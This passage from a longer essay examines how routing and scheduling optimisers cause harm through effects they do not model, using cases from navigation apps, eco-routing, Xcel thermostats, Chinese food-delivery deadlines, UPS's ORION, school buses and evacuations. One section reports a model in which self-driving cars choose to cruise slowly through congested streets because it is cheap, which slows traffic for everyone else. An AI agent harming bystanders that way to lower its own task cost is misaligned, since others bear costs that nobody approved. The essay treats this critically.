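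The apps often reduced total emissions. In heavy traffic in Florence, CO2 fell most, by about 27%, when 70% to 80% of drivers used an app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, with cuts of 19% to 22%. In Rome, the best average cut was only 3.3%, and four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level without an app, by between 0.5% (TomTom's fastest route) and 9.1% (Bing). Cornacchia and colleagues warn that the benefits can fade or reverse as adoption grows, but this depends heavily on the city and the service.

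In these results, the apps moved traffic towards major roads and away from small ones, which looks like the opposite of Leonia's experience. The difference probably arises because the researchers requested routes based on typical conditions, to keep the suggestions consistent with the simulated traffic, so no service could react to a crash or a queue that formed during the run. Leonia's trouble came on days when the highway was jammed. An app may therefore concentrate traffic on major roads on ordinary days, but send much of it down the same few side streets when the main road is jammed.

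Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of Google's ten-city experiment, had simulated such a failure earlier. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* describes his simulation of a freeway after an accident, run once with no app users and once with 20% of drivers using apps. With the apps, so many drivers left the freeway that queues built up at the off-ramps and slowed the freeway too. But Bayen said in 2018 that nobody had yet worked out whether the apps made traffic better or worse across a whole region.

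Cornacchia and colleagues cite Google's own 2021 study of Salt Lake City, which estimated savings of 6.5% in travel time and 1.7% in CO2, but they add that outsiders can't replicate it. Even with an average saving of that size, a few places can be seriously harmed. For example, residents of a small town can lose 15 minutes each while a metropolitan area gains.

### Who or what is at fault

Waze responded to Leonia by calling "spreading congestion across available public roads, big and small" a universal problem older than GPS. On this view, an app only reveals road space that was already there. Antoni Lorente Martínez argues instead, in *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, that the harm follows from how designers define the routing problem.

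He writes that a planner serving one driver treats the rest of the traffic as a "boundary condition", a fixed part of the surroundings like the width of a road. But every driver's route changes the conditions for the others, so the planner is solving many connected problems as though they were separate. This hardly matters on quiet roads, but in heavy traffic it encourages rat-running, which can turn side streets into the extra link of Braess's paradox.

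Lorente doesn't think apps can simply switch to the best pattern for everyone. Users want the quickest route, and a company that gave them a slower one would lose them to a competitor. As a compromise, he proposes a "hybrid" planner, which still tries to serve the individual driver but also accounts for the burden each route puts on other traffic. To implement this, he suggests an artificial currency like one that Salazar and colleagues simulated on a two-road network. Everyone starts with the same amount and nobody can buy more, so it would not favour richer drivers as a money toll would. Drivers spend the currency on routes that burden others and earn it on routes that don't, so they can save it for days when they are in a hurry.

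There is some evidence that roads have spare space. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks*, cite earlier estimates that 98% of roads are underused and that 16% of highway routes have a quicker alternative. They then measured how many practical alternatives trips have in 56 cities. Their score counts up to ten routes that take at most 30% longer than the fastest, and multiplies the count by how little the routes overlap. Among trips with a score near zero, 12.5% were severely congested, compared with 2.2% of those with a score near ten. Location may explain part of this difference, since trips near city centres have the fewest alternatives and centres are busy anyway.

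Many roads therefore do have room for more cars. But in its reply, Waze counts an empty residential street as unused, when residents were using the empty space to back out of their driveways or let children walk to school. The reply also fits poorly with Cornacchia's simulations, in which high adoption of the apps led drivers to use fewer roads than before.

Lorente's hybrid planner has a related weakness. Suppose 200 drivers leave a jammed highway and save three minutes each by cutting through a town, while 20 residents each lose 12 minutes getting out of their driveways. The drivers gain 600 minutes in total and the residents lose 240, so a planner that counted everyone's travel time would approve the detour. The net gain would be larger still if the highway sped up too. Counting other drivers' time therefore doesn't protect the residents. Designers would also have to count noise and danger,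 or limit the traffic on any one street.

No routing formula can settle the remaining disagreement about whose streets they are. Rosa had a fair point that public roads don't belong only to the people who live on them. Lorente's most convincing claim is a narrower one about responsibility, that an unforeseen harm may be an accident but becomes a design choice once designers know about it and leave it in place. By early 2018 the companies knew about Leonia. Waze applauded the town's closures and left the town to protect the streets itself.

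### Why saving each car's fuel can waste the city's

Google Maps now by default suggests the route with the lowest CO2 emissions for each driver, according to the University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*. The project, led by the engineer Michael Levin, starts from the concern that this change could raise total emissions, because each driver's route affects congestion, which in turn affects how much fuel other cars use.

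An invented example shows how this could happen. A thousand drivers choose between a motorway and a shorter road through a town. The motorway always takes 20 minutes and one litre of fuel. If a share x of the drivers take the town road, each of them needs

time = 15 + 10x minutes

fuel = 0.6 + 0.4x litres

because more cars mean more stopping and starting. When everyone wants the quickest route, half the drivers take each road and every trip lasts 20 minutes. Those on the town road burn 0.8 litres and those on the motorway burn one, for a total of 900 litres.

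Suppose an app gives each driver the route that burns the least fuel. As long as anyone is still on the motorway, the town road burns less fuel for each driver, so all 1,000 drivers end up on the town road. Each burns a litre, for a total of 1,000 litres, and each trip takes 25 minutes. The app has slowed the drivers down and increased the fuel they burn by 11%, although no driver could save fuel by switching back alone.

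The remedy is the same as for travel time. One more car on the town road burns 0.6 + 0.4x litres itself and makes the others burn another 0.4x between them. Together this comes to 0.6 + 0.8x, which stays below the motorway's one litre only until half the drivers have switched. A planner that used this marginal cost would stop there and keep the total at 900. (In this example, the quickest routes happen to give the same result. With other numbers they wouldn't.)

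Levin's project tries to do this for real networks. A planner with the right marginal costs is guaranteed to find the pattern with the lowest total emissions. But calculating those costs requires a realistic prediction of how each driver's choice affects everyone else, and an app has to do it in real time. The team therefore proposed a shortcut for estimating the costs, to be tested in simulation. The proposal builds on *How Does Eco-Routing Affect Total System Emissions?* (Cotta Antúnez and Levin, 2022), which uses equilibrium models of city networks. According to the project's summary, the preliminary work showed that sending each driver along the lowest-emission route could produce more emissions than sending each along the quickest.

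The evidence so far is mixed. In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations, TomTom's eco routes followed much the same trend as the other services, which supports the argument that a green route for one car isn't necessarily green for a city. But the eco service was not among the four that raised Rome's emissions above the level without an app, and it kept helping there until 70% of drivers used it, whereas the fastest-route version stopped helping at 40%.

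### Cars that prefer a traffic jam

Fuel-saving routes can cause congestion by accident, but Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, modelled automated cars that would benefit from seeking it out. In his argument, as described in a 2019 Bloomberg column republished by TechCentral, a car that has dropped its owner in the city centre can pay to park there, drive to an area with cheaper parking, go home, or keep moving until the owner needs it.

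A car that is driving around only to pass the time costs less per hour at lower speeds, because it covers less distance. At 14 kilometres an hour, San Francisco's average speed in the evening rush hour in 2017, cruising would cost $1.98 an hour, while creeping along in a jam could cost as little as $0.29. An eight-hour wait would therefore cost about $16 at the first rate or $2.30 at the second, compared with the $47 that the column gives for eight hours of parking in central Sydney. The model predicts that a car minimising its cruising cost will choose congested streets, especially if it is electric, since electric cars lose less efficiency at low speeds.

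Millard-Ball calculated that cruising would be the cheapest option for 40% of trips to downtown San Francisco. Fewer than 4,000 cruising cars would be enough to slow some streets to about 1.6 kilometres an hour. Delaying everyone else costs a cruising car's owner nothing, and even saves the owner money if they pay by distance. In the terms of the earlier theory, the cars have an instrumental control incentive over congestion, specifically to increase it.

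This is a prediction from a model, and nobody has observed it. It applies best to cars that individuals own. A shared fleet could pick up another passenger instead of waiting, although Millard-Ball expects it would still have to park or cruise when demand was low. His calculation also leaves out that, according to the column, a car stuck at walking pace might not reach its owner on time. An owner who cared about punctuality would tell the car to wait somewhere else.

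Cities could make parking cheap enough to compete with cruising, but they would need more parking spaces and would lose a way of discouraging people from driving into the centre. Charging for road use by the kilometre would add to the incentive to cruise slowly. An hourly charge would be the same at any speed and, if high enough, would make cruising no cheaper than parking.

### Thermostats that customers could not override

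Leonia's commuters could ignore the app, and the town relied mainly on signs to enforce its ban. In Colorado, by contrast, the utility Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 households' internet-connected thermostats on 30 August 2022 and locked the settings for hours. Hot weather and the unexpected loss of a power plant had left it short of electricity.

The households had chosen to join Xcel's AC Rewards programme, which paid $100 for joining and $25 a year and had enrolled about 45,600 customers, according to KNSI (2022). The programme let the utility turn down their air conditioning when demand was high. Customers could normally override the change, but not in an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Xcel said this was the first such use in the programme's six years, in a statement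 quoted in Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022).

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that a customer, Talarico, found his thermostat locked at 78 or 79 degrees Fahrenheit (about 26°C) when it was 90 outside. He had expected to be able to override it as usual. Others reported 88 degrees (31°C) indoors. Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary.

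Xcel's reply is partly persuasive, because customers had accepted the terms and taken the money. But the override had worked for six years, so customers expected it to keep working, and they could easily overlook a clause that nobody had ever seen in use. KNSI reports that some felt dumb for having signed up. Google's rerouted drivers, by contrast, had apparently not heard about the experiment, though they could refuse the route.

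In the lockout, people removed an override in advance, by contract, rather than an optimiser discovering that it could do better without them. The reason for the clause is still easy to express as a score. If each locked air conditioner saves one kilowatt, 22,000 of them save 22 megawatts, and if a third of the customers override, the saving falls by about seven megawatts. People are also most likely to override on the hottest days, when the grid most needs the saving. Unlike a few minutes' delay on a motorway, a power shortage can cause a blackout that also affects people who never joined the programme.

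A utility can also ask customers to use less electricity. The Colorado General Assembly, in a brief on managing electricity demand, describes emergency alerts of this kind, including one that Xcel issued in August 2025 during high temperatures and another plant outage. Xcel has about 1.3 million customers in the state, so an appeal would save as much as the lockout if one customer in 60 voluntarily made the same cut. The utility can't be sure that they will, but it knows roughly how much electricity locking thermostats will save.

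A lock also blocks every override, whatever the reason for it. Someone who wants to be a little cooler and someone caring for a baby or a sick parent press the same button, and the thermostat records only a new temperature. Talarico complained about the heat, but that is little evidence of why other people override. Xcel could ask customers for their reasons on ordinary days, when an override puts little strain on the grid, and use the answers to decide which households should still be able to override in an emergency.

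## Case reports from delivery firms and school buses

Xcel's customers could not override their thermostats during the emergency, but delivery workers can usually deviate from their software's instructions. If they do, they may lose part of their pay or have an awkward talk with a manager. In China, many food-delivery riders have broken traffic laws to meet the software's deadlines.

Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, control almost 98% of China's food delivery market and compete on low fees and fast deliveries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Their software assigns orders to riders and sets the time allowed for each. In September 2020 the state-owned magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation of this system. Its reporters spoke to about 30 riders, as well as station managers and sociologists. The website Chuang (2020) translated the investigation into English.

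### How faster riders can shorten the deadline

A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. In October 2019, an Ele.me rider in Beijing saw his limit for two kilometres drop from 32 minutes to 30. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020).

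The investigation describes a loop that begins with the penalty for lateness. A freelance rider who was even a minute late lost half the fee. Late orders also lowered a station's rating and income, and the bottom tenth of stations in each region risked closure, so station managers also had reason to hurry riders. Riders responded by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. One in Shanghai estimated that going the wrong way saved him five minutes per delivery. Another calculated that he would complete half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has contacted nearly a hundred riders, calls this rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm", a practice that the software's control forces on riders.

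When a system learns from past deliveries how long a trip takes, fast deliveries lower its estimate of the time riders need, and the next deadline will be shorter.

Suppose a lawful delivery takes 35 minutes, and every month the platform sets the limit at the previous month's average. Riders aim to arrive two minutes early to be safe, breaking whatever rules they must. The average falls to 33 minutes, which becomes the next limit, so riders aim for 31. After five such reductions the limit is 25 minutes, although a lawful delivery still takes 35. The loop stops only when riders cannot go any faster or would rather pay the penalty. This is another case of performative prediction, because the forecast helps bring about the delivery times it predicts.

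Nobody outside the companies has shown that their software worked this way. Both companies refused to let the magazine's reporters talk to their algorithm teams, and a Meituan engineer said the details were a trade secret. The former station manager also recalled that Meituan told stations to speed up in three notices, so people at the company may have decided on some of the cuts themselves. In the newspaper column *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, 黃 (2020), an accounting professor in Hong Kong, names the growing number of people willing to do the work as another cause, but considers the learning algorithm more important.

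### Time that the software left out

The deadlines could be too short even without a loop. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for a few days found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and based her time limit on the shortest route. A rider in Guizhou showed reporters a screenshot of a route that sent him against the traffic for nearly two kilometres. He had to either follow it and risk an accident or take a longer route and risk being late.

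The software also had to predict how long restaurants and lifts would take. Meituan's estimates accounted for how fast riders could get up and down tall buildings, but one rider waited so long for a lift at a Beijing hospital that his next six orders were late. Wang Shengyao, a senior algorithm expert at Meituan, acknowledged that preparation times were very hard to predict, even from past orders. One rider waited 40 minutes for a restaurant to cook soup. The restaurant faced no penalty for the delay, and the rider had to make up the time on the road.

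An error of this kind would matter less if the platform adjusted the deadline to match, for example by adding 15 minutes when a restaurant takes 15 minutes longer than predicted. When the deadline is fixed, the rider has to make up the delay to meet it, and the resulting data may show only that the order arrived on time.

### Counting the accidents

Police figures show that the work was dangerous. Over seven months of 2018, Chengdu police recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by riders and 196 accidents, with 155 people killed or injured. Shanghai has the longest run of figures, but its counts combine food riders with parcel couriers.

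| Period | Accidents | Deaths | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 117 | 9 | 134 |
| First half of 2019 | 325 | 5 | not reported |
| 2020, to 28 December | 423 | 7 | 347 |

The 2017 figures are from Sina Online, the 2019 figures from HKU's *Food Delivery Platform* and the 2020 figures from the news site Huanqiu. The monthly average number of accidents fell from about 54 in 2019 to about 35 in 2020, perhaps partly because of the pandemic. Legal Daily (2022), a Chinese newspaper, cites the counts for those years as evidence that accidents kept increasing, but the 2019 count covers only half a year, while the 2020 count covers the whole year.

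Accidents have probably risen since 2017, but by less than the recorded increase. In 2017 there were more injured people than accidents, while in 2020 there were fewer, so the later count may include minor collisions that the earlier one left out. Injuries rose to about two and a half times their 2017 level, and deaths fell slightly. Deliveries also increased over these years, and none of the figures gives accidents per delivery. Sun Ping considers shorter deadlines the most important cause. The riders' accounts make that plausible, but these totals aren't enough to separate the effect of shorter deadlines from that of more riders on the road.

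### Changing the deadline or policing the rider

Before Renwu's investigation appeared, most safety measures targeted riders. Meituan told The Nation, for *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, that it gave riders periodic safety training and used technology such as smart scooters and headsets to protect them. None of the riders Renwu's reporters interviewed had received a headset. The app also showed safety videos at random moments, including during deliveries, and riders could not take more orders until the video ended. One rider stopped at the roadside to watch and was hit by a bicycle.

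In Shanghai's Pudong district, police required delivery riders to wear numbered electronic vests. Riders received 12 penalty points for not wearing a vest, six for running a red light and three for riding against the traffic. A rider who reached 36 points could lose the right to work. On one avenue, over 70% of riders wore the vest during the day, when more police were on duty, but far fewer did after dark. Some riders wearing the vest still broke traffic laws, and the penalty system did not give riders more time to deliver.

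The day after the investigation appeared, Meituan apologised and promised riders eight more minutes per delivery, lower penalties and further extensions in hazardous weather, as reported in Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Critics said this made customers responsible for a problem the company had caused. An offer would also help with only one order, while a rider may be carrying several. In 2021, regulators advised the platforms not to use the strictest delivery times as the standard for riders.

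In November 2022, after these changes, Legal Daily reported that the system still calculated time limits from shortest routes that included riding against traffic, and that late riders could lose up to 70% of the fee. It described a part-time rider, He Tingting, who had 45 minutes to collect fried chicken 5.9 kilometres away and deliver it another 2.7 kilometres. She had decided to obey the traffic laws, and her scooter could not exceed the legal limit of 25 kilometres an hour. She arrived 11 minutes late and lost 3.8 yuan of her 4.8-yuan fee.

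At 25 kilometres an hour, the whole distance takes about 21 minutes, so her deadline was possible on an empty road. With junctions and red lights, the ride to the shopping centre took 35 minutes, and finding the shop in the basement took another five. Her experience shows that such deadlines still existed after two years of public attention, though not how common they were.

### The software and the people behind it

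Meituan's eight extra minutes are good evidence that people at the company were responsible for the short deadlines. They were able to offer the extra time within a day but chose not to until the story spread, so the deadlines were not a fact about cities that the software had discovered. Sun Ping, who also interviewed the platforms' programmers, similarly concluded that they carry out rules that the platforms make.

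In a 2017 article, Meituan's technical team said its dispatch software optimised three things, efficiency, experience and cost, and reported that four riders could now do work that used to take five. Rider safety was not on the list, so the software could favour a dangerous short cut even if no manager wanted riders to take risks.

Managers could also make things worse by overriding a software limit that protected riders. Meituan's system stopped assigning orders to a rider who already had 12, but during storms and holidays the former station manager could assign more by hand. He said one rider could handle at most 26. An Ele.me station manager said that managers intervened like this to make every rider work at the limit of their speed and ability.

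Interviews can establish that learned deadlines and managers' orders to speed up both occurred, but not how much each contributed to accidents. To separate their effects, a researcher would need the platforms' records of every change to the time limits and who or what made it. A trial would be better still, in which the platform froze the limits in some districts, let the software keep adjusting them in others, and compared accidents per delivery.

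### Building a route that drivers could follow

UPS had to deal with drivers' habits before its routing software, ORION, could work. ORION chooses the order in which the company's roughly 55,000 American van drivers make their stops, typically 140 to 160 a day each. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the work from inside the company.

Previously, drivers had followed a "base route", a standard path through their area, and adjusted it using their own judgement. The first version of ORION did not use the base route and searched for the cheapest order that met the promised delivery times. After months of road tests, the team concluded that drivers couldn't use the results. The order changed from day to day, so drivers spent longer searching the van for parcels. Businesses that expected early deliveries got them near the end of the day. Drivers also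 had knowledge that was missing from the software, such as when to avoid a school because the children were leaving. Levis later said that the project was nearly cancelled in 2007 (Rosenbush and Stevens, 2015, *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver*).

The team then spent months building routes by hand for one area of Pennsylvania to find out what made a good one. The version that followed minimises, in simplified form,

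cost = travel + waiting + lateness + Σ (a · E + b · L)

For each customer, E is how many places before its normal range the stop falls in the day's order, and L is how many places after. The weights a and b are the penalties for each place early or late. Suppose a customer is normally between third and tenth, and b is $0.75. Moving the stop to twelfth adds $1.50 in penalties, so ORION makes the move if it saves $2 of driving. Moving it to fourteenth adds $3, so a saving of $2.50 isn't enough. The designers also raised the cost of left turns and of zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely.

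Drivers had not been right about everything, however. After a demonstration in 2007, a UPS vice president asked whether the company had been "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it". The new version kept enough of the old pattern to be usable and changed it where the savings were large enough to justify it.

UPS spent $295 million on ORION and counted $320 million in savings by the end of 2015. It expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year once all its American drivers used the software. An internal finance group with no stake in the project verified the estimates. They also fit the mileage figures that Rosenbush and Stevens report. Routes became seven to eight miles shorter on average, and UPS valued each mile cut per driver at $50 million a year, which gives $350 million to $400 million. Both sets of figures come from UPS, though, so their agreement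 shows only that its accounts are consistent.

### Scoring drivers on obedience

UPS measured whether drivers followed the order of stops that ORION had planned, known as the "trace". *Meet ORION* (2014), by TDU, a reform group within the drivers' union, the Teamsters, gives the company's target as 85% of the time. Drivers who fell below the target, or drove more miles than ORION predicted, had to explain themselves to managers. TDU opposes the system and warned its members about discipline, so it had reason to describe the worst cases. Rosenbush and Stevens give a milder account, in which drivers could choose not to use ORION but had to say why. A UPS spokeswoman told them that drivers should use their own judgement.

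If the score counts stops, a driver with 150 stops can make about 22 of them out of order and still score 85%. That may be enough on most days. But leaving the trace to avoid a closed road lowers the score as much as leaving it out of habit, even though only the first saves time. One driver complained that ORION had made his urban routes longer, with more left turns and reversing. If he was right, he could raise his score by following ORION's route even when it was worse than his own.

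Holland and colleagues concede that some drivers do better than ORION, partly because the data are imperfect and partly because people notice things that the software misses. A compliance target discourages those drivers from using what they know. But it has a purpose, because ORION's adjustments to the base route were better on average than the drivers', and a driver who dislikes change may abandon a good route before giving it a fair try. BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* reports that many people at UPS didn't believe an algorithm could improve on decades of experience.

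UPS treated drivers' objections as evidence while it was introducing ORION. Trainers spent about six days on each route, correcting maps, asking drivers about local details and riding with them to find out what ORION got wrong. Planners also used feedback from ORION's routes to improve the base routes. But conditions keep changing after the trainers leave. If managers treat a departure from the route mainly as a fault, drivers have less reason to report what caused it, and the company loses that information.

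ORION did not create this style of management. TDU's *Electronic OJS UPS Rolls Out New Spyware* (2009) describes managers questioning drivers about leaving the trace when only a few drivers were testing ORION. In The Nation's *These Workers Have a New Demand*, a driver who had spent ten days in a coma after being hit by a car says managers threatened to fire him when he returned to work and delivered fewer parcels per hour than before. According to a press report that TDU republished as *To Increase Productivity, UPS Monitors Drivers' Every Move*, the drivers' contract barred UPS from disciplining them based on data alone. TDU objected that the contract made an exception for dishonesty.

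Later changes to ORION gave drivers one less reason to leave its planned route. The original version fixed the order of stops in the morning, so it couldn't respond to an accident at noon. UPS added turn-by-turn directions in 2019 and then developed a version that updates routes during the day. An executive said in 2021 that this version saved another two to four miles per driver, according to Supply Chain Dive. It should reduce how often drivers have to choose between following the plan and avoiding traffic, but it can respond only to changes that appear in its data.

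Amazon's 2021 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge treated the sequences that experienced drivers chose as knowledge for software to learn from. A program trained this way might learn to avoid a street that drivers avoid, without anyone having to write down the reason. It might also copy the inefficient habits that UPS wanted to remove. To tell useful departures from the planned route from inefficient ones, a company has to compare the planned route with the driver's route on time, distance and safety.

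### School buses and family timetables

School-bus planners also need to know how long each stop takes. In August 2023, Louisville's school-bus service failed on the first day of new routes planned with software. Small errors can grow into a failure like this. In an invented example, a bus makes three runs in a row, each with 15 stops, and the plan allows 30 seconds for boarding at each stop. If boarding takes 90 seconds, every run lasts 15 minutes longer than planned. With no spare time between runs, the first group arrives 15 minutes late, the second 30 and the third 45. If the driver also has to cover an absent colleague's route, the children on that route wait until all three runs are over. A plan with more slack would need more buses and look less efficient.

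A timetable can also run as planned and still be unacceptable. Boston abandoned a computer-generated school timetable in 2017 after families objected. Suppose a city needs 60 bus runs every morning. If all its schools start together, it needs 60 buses. If there are three starting times far enough apart, each bus can make three runs and the city needs only 20. A program that minimises the number of buses will therefore spread out the starting times, even if some parents can no longer get to work on time and some older children can no longer collect younger ones.

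Designers could add a penalty for changing a school's hours, much as ORION has one for changing a customer's place in the delivery order. Families would then keep more of the arrangements they have made around the current timetable. But the penalty would apply to bad hours as well as good ones, so a family whose school already starts too early would find it harder to get a change.

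## Case reports from evacuations and blackouts: panic and other unmodelled reactions

Evacuation planners rarely have data on how people will react, because most of the people they plan for have never had to flee their homes. The planners have to make an assumption, and many would assume panic.

### What "panic" means

Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, separates two meanings of "panic". Some writers use it for extreme and groundless fear. Others use it for flight in which people drop even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Fear doesn't necessarily lead to flight, and flight requires some hope of escape. People trapped in a sunken submarine don't panic in the second sense, because they see no way out.

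*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists conditions that make panic flight more likely: escape routes seem to be closing fast, running seems the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. These conditions might occur together in a burning nightclub, but they rarely do in disasters that affect a whole town.

### A crowd at a narrow exit

In 2000, Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, modelled a crowd as particles that steer themselves. Each simulated person accelerates according to

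m · dv/dt = m · (v₀ − v)/τ + forces from other people + forces from walls

where m is the person's mass, v is their velocity, v₀ is the velocity they want, and τ is the time they take to adjust, about half a second. The force from another person has up to three parts.

| Part | Formula | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to keep a distance | A · e^((r − d)/B) | Always, but weakly beyond arm's length |
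| Resistance to being squeezed | k · (r − d) | On contact |
| Friction | κ · (r − d) · Δv | On contact |

Here d is the distance between the two people's centres and r is the sum of their radii, so r − d is how far their bodies press into each other. Δv is how fast they slide past each other, and A, B, k and κ are constants.

In the main simulation, 200 people leave a square room through a door one metre wide. The room empties sooner as their desired speed rises to about 1.5 metres per second, the pace of a nervous walk. Above that speed, the room takes longer to empty. People wedge themselves into an arch across the doorway, the arch breaks and a group gets out, and then a new arch forms. Helbing and colleagues call this the "faster-is-slower effect".

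A rough calculation with their settings shows where the effect comes from. A person of 80 kilograms who wants to walk at 1.5 metres per second but is standing still pushes forward with 80 × 1.5/0.5 = 240 newtons. People's wish to keep their distance produces a force of up to 2,000 newtons before two of them touch. In a stationary line, it therefore takes nine people pushing from behind to bring the front two into contact. If they all want to run at 5 metres per second, each pushes with 800 newtons and it takes only three. Once people touch, friction also resists their movement. Two people who press one centimetre into each other and slide past at half a metre per second create 1,200 newtons of friction, which is more than either of them can push.

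Delay can make the crowd push harder. In one version of the model, a person's desired speed rises towards a maximum as their actual speed falls further below the speed they originally wanted. If someone with a maximum desired speed of 5 metres per second starts out wanting to walk at 1 but manages only 0.5, their desired speed rises to 3, which is fast enough to clog the door.

Surprisingly, a wide section in the middle of an escape corridor made movement about 20% less efficient, because people spread out there and then had to squeeze back in, while columns placed off-centre in front of an exit improved the flow. In a smoky room with two hidden doors, a mixture of following neighbours and searching alone worked best. People who only followed crowded at one door, and people who only searched alone found a door by luck.

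Helbing and colleagues could not find data on real escapes to test the model quantitatively, so they fitted it to ordinary pedestrian traffic, such as a flow of 0.73 people per second through a one-metre door. Helbing's later review, *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, adds that the effect doesn't depend on friction switching on suddenly at contact. That makes the result less likely to be an artefact of one formula, but it still comes from a simulation.

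The delay in the doorway simulation does not depend on anyone behaving irrationally. Everyone in a burning room has good reason to leave quickly, and the delay arises because they all try to do so at once, much as every driver in Braess's network takes the new link. Helbing and colleagues call the weight that people give to their neighbours' direction the "panic parameter", but following others through smoke may be the most sensible thing a person can do.

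### How rarely people panic

Researchers who studied real disasters found little blind panic. According to Quarantelli, Johnson (1988) examined a nightclub fire in which 160 people died and a stampede at a rock concert in which 11 died. Most of those involved cooperated instead of fighting to get out, and their strong emotions did not lead them to act against their own interests. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. Clarke (2002) mentions some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm of the Second World War as an exception.

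Reports of panic can also be wrong. Quarantelli describes a Swedish radio station that broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. A later survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and none had fled.

These findings are consistent with the crowd model, since cooperative people can still die in a crush if too many of them head for the same door. But they contradict the assumption that a crowd will become a mob, which tempts planners to delay warnings and restrict people's choices. If people are likely to act sensibly but without knowing what everyone else is doing, it is better to warn them early, give them several ways out and tell them which routes are filling up.

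Mawson (2005) proposes a third model of human behaviour, in which people under threat move towards familiar people and places, whether or not it is safe to do so. On this view, some parents would drive into an evacuation zone to fetch a child. A routing system designed only for outward traffic would treat such a parent's route as an error, like the mother's in the imagined city.

### Hurricane Rita

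In September 2005, forecasters expected Hurricane Rita to hit the Texas coast near Galveston as a Category 4 storm, the second-highest category. Houston had just taken in more than 200,000 people who had fled Hurricane Katrina (Public Health Watch, 2026). Earlier that year, Texas had reviewed its hurricane plans, which allowed officials to order evacuations and prescribe routes.

An estimated 3.7 million people left the Houston area and the coast in the Hurricane Rita evacuation, according to Risk and Resilience Hub's *Evacuation Planning In Texas Before and After Hurricane Rita*. In a poll reported in Mack's *Most Say They'd Evacuate Again* (2005), half of Houston-area residents said they had fled, and many of them lived outside the mandatory evacuation areas. Jack Little, who chaired the state's task force on the evacuation, said the trouble began when this voluntary evacuation came on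 top of the mandatory one and clogged the roads. The state's plan ran to nearly 200 pages, but Little said that "there was no fuel plan", according to press coverage quoted by the blog Off the Kuff.

The Los Angeles Times' *Texas Reshapes Disaster Plan After Hurricanes* (2006) reports that hundreds of vehicles ran out of fuel during the evacuation for Hurricane Rita, leaving people in the heat without water. Risk and Resilience Hub gives a preliminary figure of 118 deaths connected with the hurricane. News reports linked at least 60 of them to the evacuation, including 23 residents of an assisted-living home who died in a bus fire. The state had not determined how many deaths were due to the storm and how many to the evacuation. Rita came ashore further east, near the Louisiana border.

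Each household's decision was reasonable. Sippel, Beckman and colleagues, who interviewed 120 residents of the Texas coast, attribute the major evacuations to uncertain forecasts combined with the aftermath of Katrina. A Houston family that had just watched New Orleans flood and was now hearing about a Category 4 storm could decide to leave without panicking.

A hypothetical example shows why extra evacuees matter so much. Suppose the roads out of a region carry 6,000 cars an hour, and there are 60,000 cars on the coast, where the danger is, and 120,000 inland. Officials tell inland drivers to wait until the coastal drivers have left, but some set off with them.

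| Share of inland drivers who leave early | Hours until the last coastal car is out |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 20 |
| All | 30 |

Total delay, including time spent waiting at home, is the same in every row because the roads release 6,000 cars an hour regardless of who is in them. An optimiser scored on total delay would therefore score no better by letting coastal residents leave first. Officials do have a reason to let them go first, but staged departure depends on inland families staying put while others escape. If officials order the evacuation 12 hours before the storm, the plan fails once more than 10% of inland drivers leave early.

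Officials can plan for partial compliance by ordering the evacuation earlier. With 20 hours' notice, everyone on the coast would get out in time even if half of the inland drivers ignored the request. But forecasts are less certain that far ahead, so officials would order more evacuations for storms that miss, and people who had sat in traffic unnecessarily might not leave the next time.

The poll shows little sign of that reluctance. Even after the jams, 62% of Houston-area residents said they would leave if another Category 4 storm threatened the city, more than had left for Rita. If they all left, an evacuation plan sized to Rita would be too small. However, survey answers only weakly predict what people will do, as the invented road detours showed.

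Little's task force recommended that the governor direct future mass evacuations, so that one person would have authority over several counties. Texas also set up five regional evacuation plans. A single command can stop neighbouring counties from sending their traffic onto the same road, but families can still leave early. In August 2026, Brian Murray, deputy emergency management coordinator for Harris County, which contains Houston, told Public Health Watch that he hoped for a more organised evacuation than before, but that it was "impossible to predict" whether people would leave when told to.

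### Roads emptied by fire

A navigation app can rate evacuated roads as fast because they are empty. On 6 December 2017, the Skirball fire closed part of Interstate 405 in Los Angeles and forced evacuations in the Bel Air neighbourhood. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that police cautioned drivers about using navigation apps. According to a city council motion described by MyNewsLA, apps such as Waze and Google Maps were guiding drivers into evacuation areas because their data showed no traffic there.

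On an ordinary morning an empty street is usually a fast one, so the assumption behind this routing was good until the fire. It then failed in the way the Lucas critique describes, because the streets were empty for a new reason. The apps did not need a model of panic to avoid this failure, but they did need data showing that residents had left and why.

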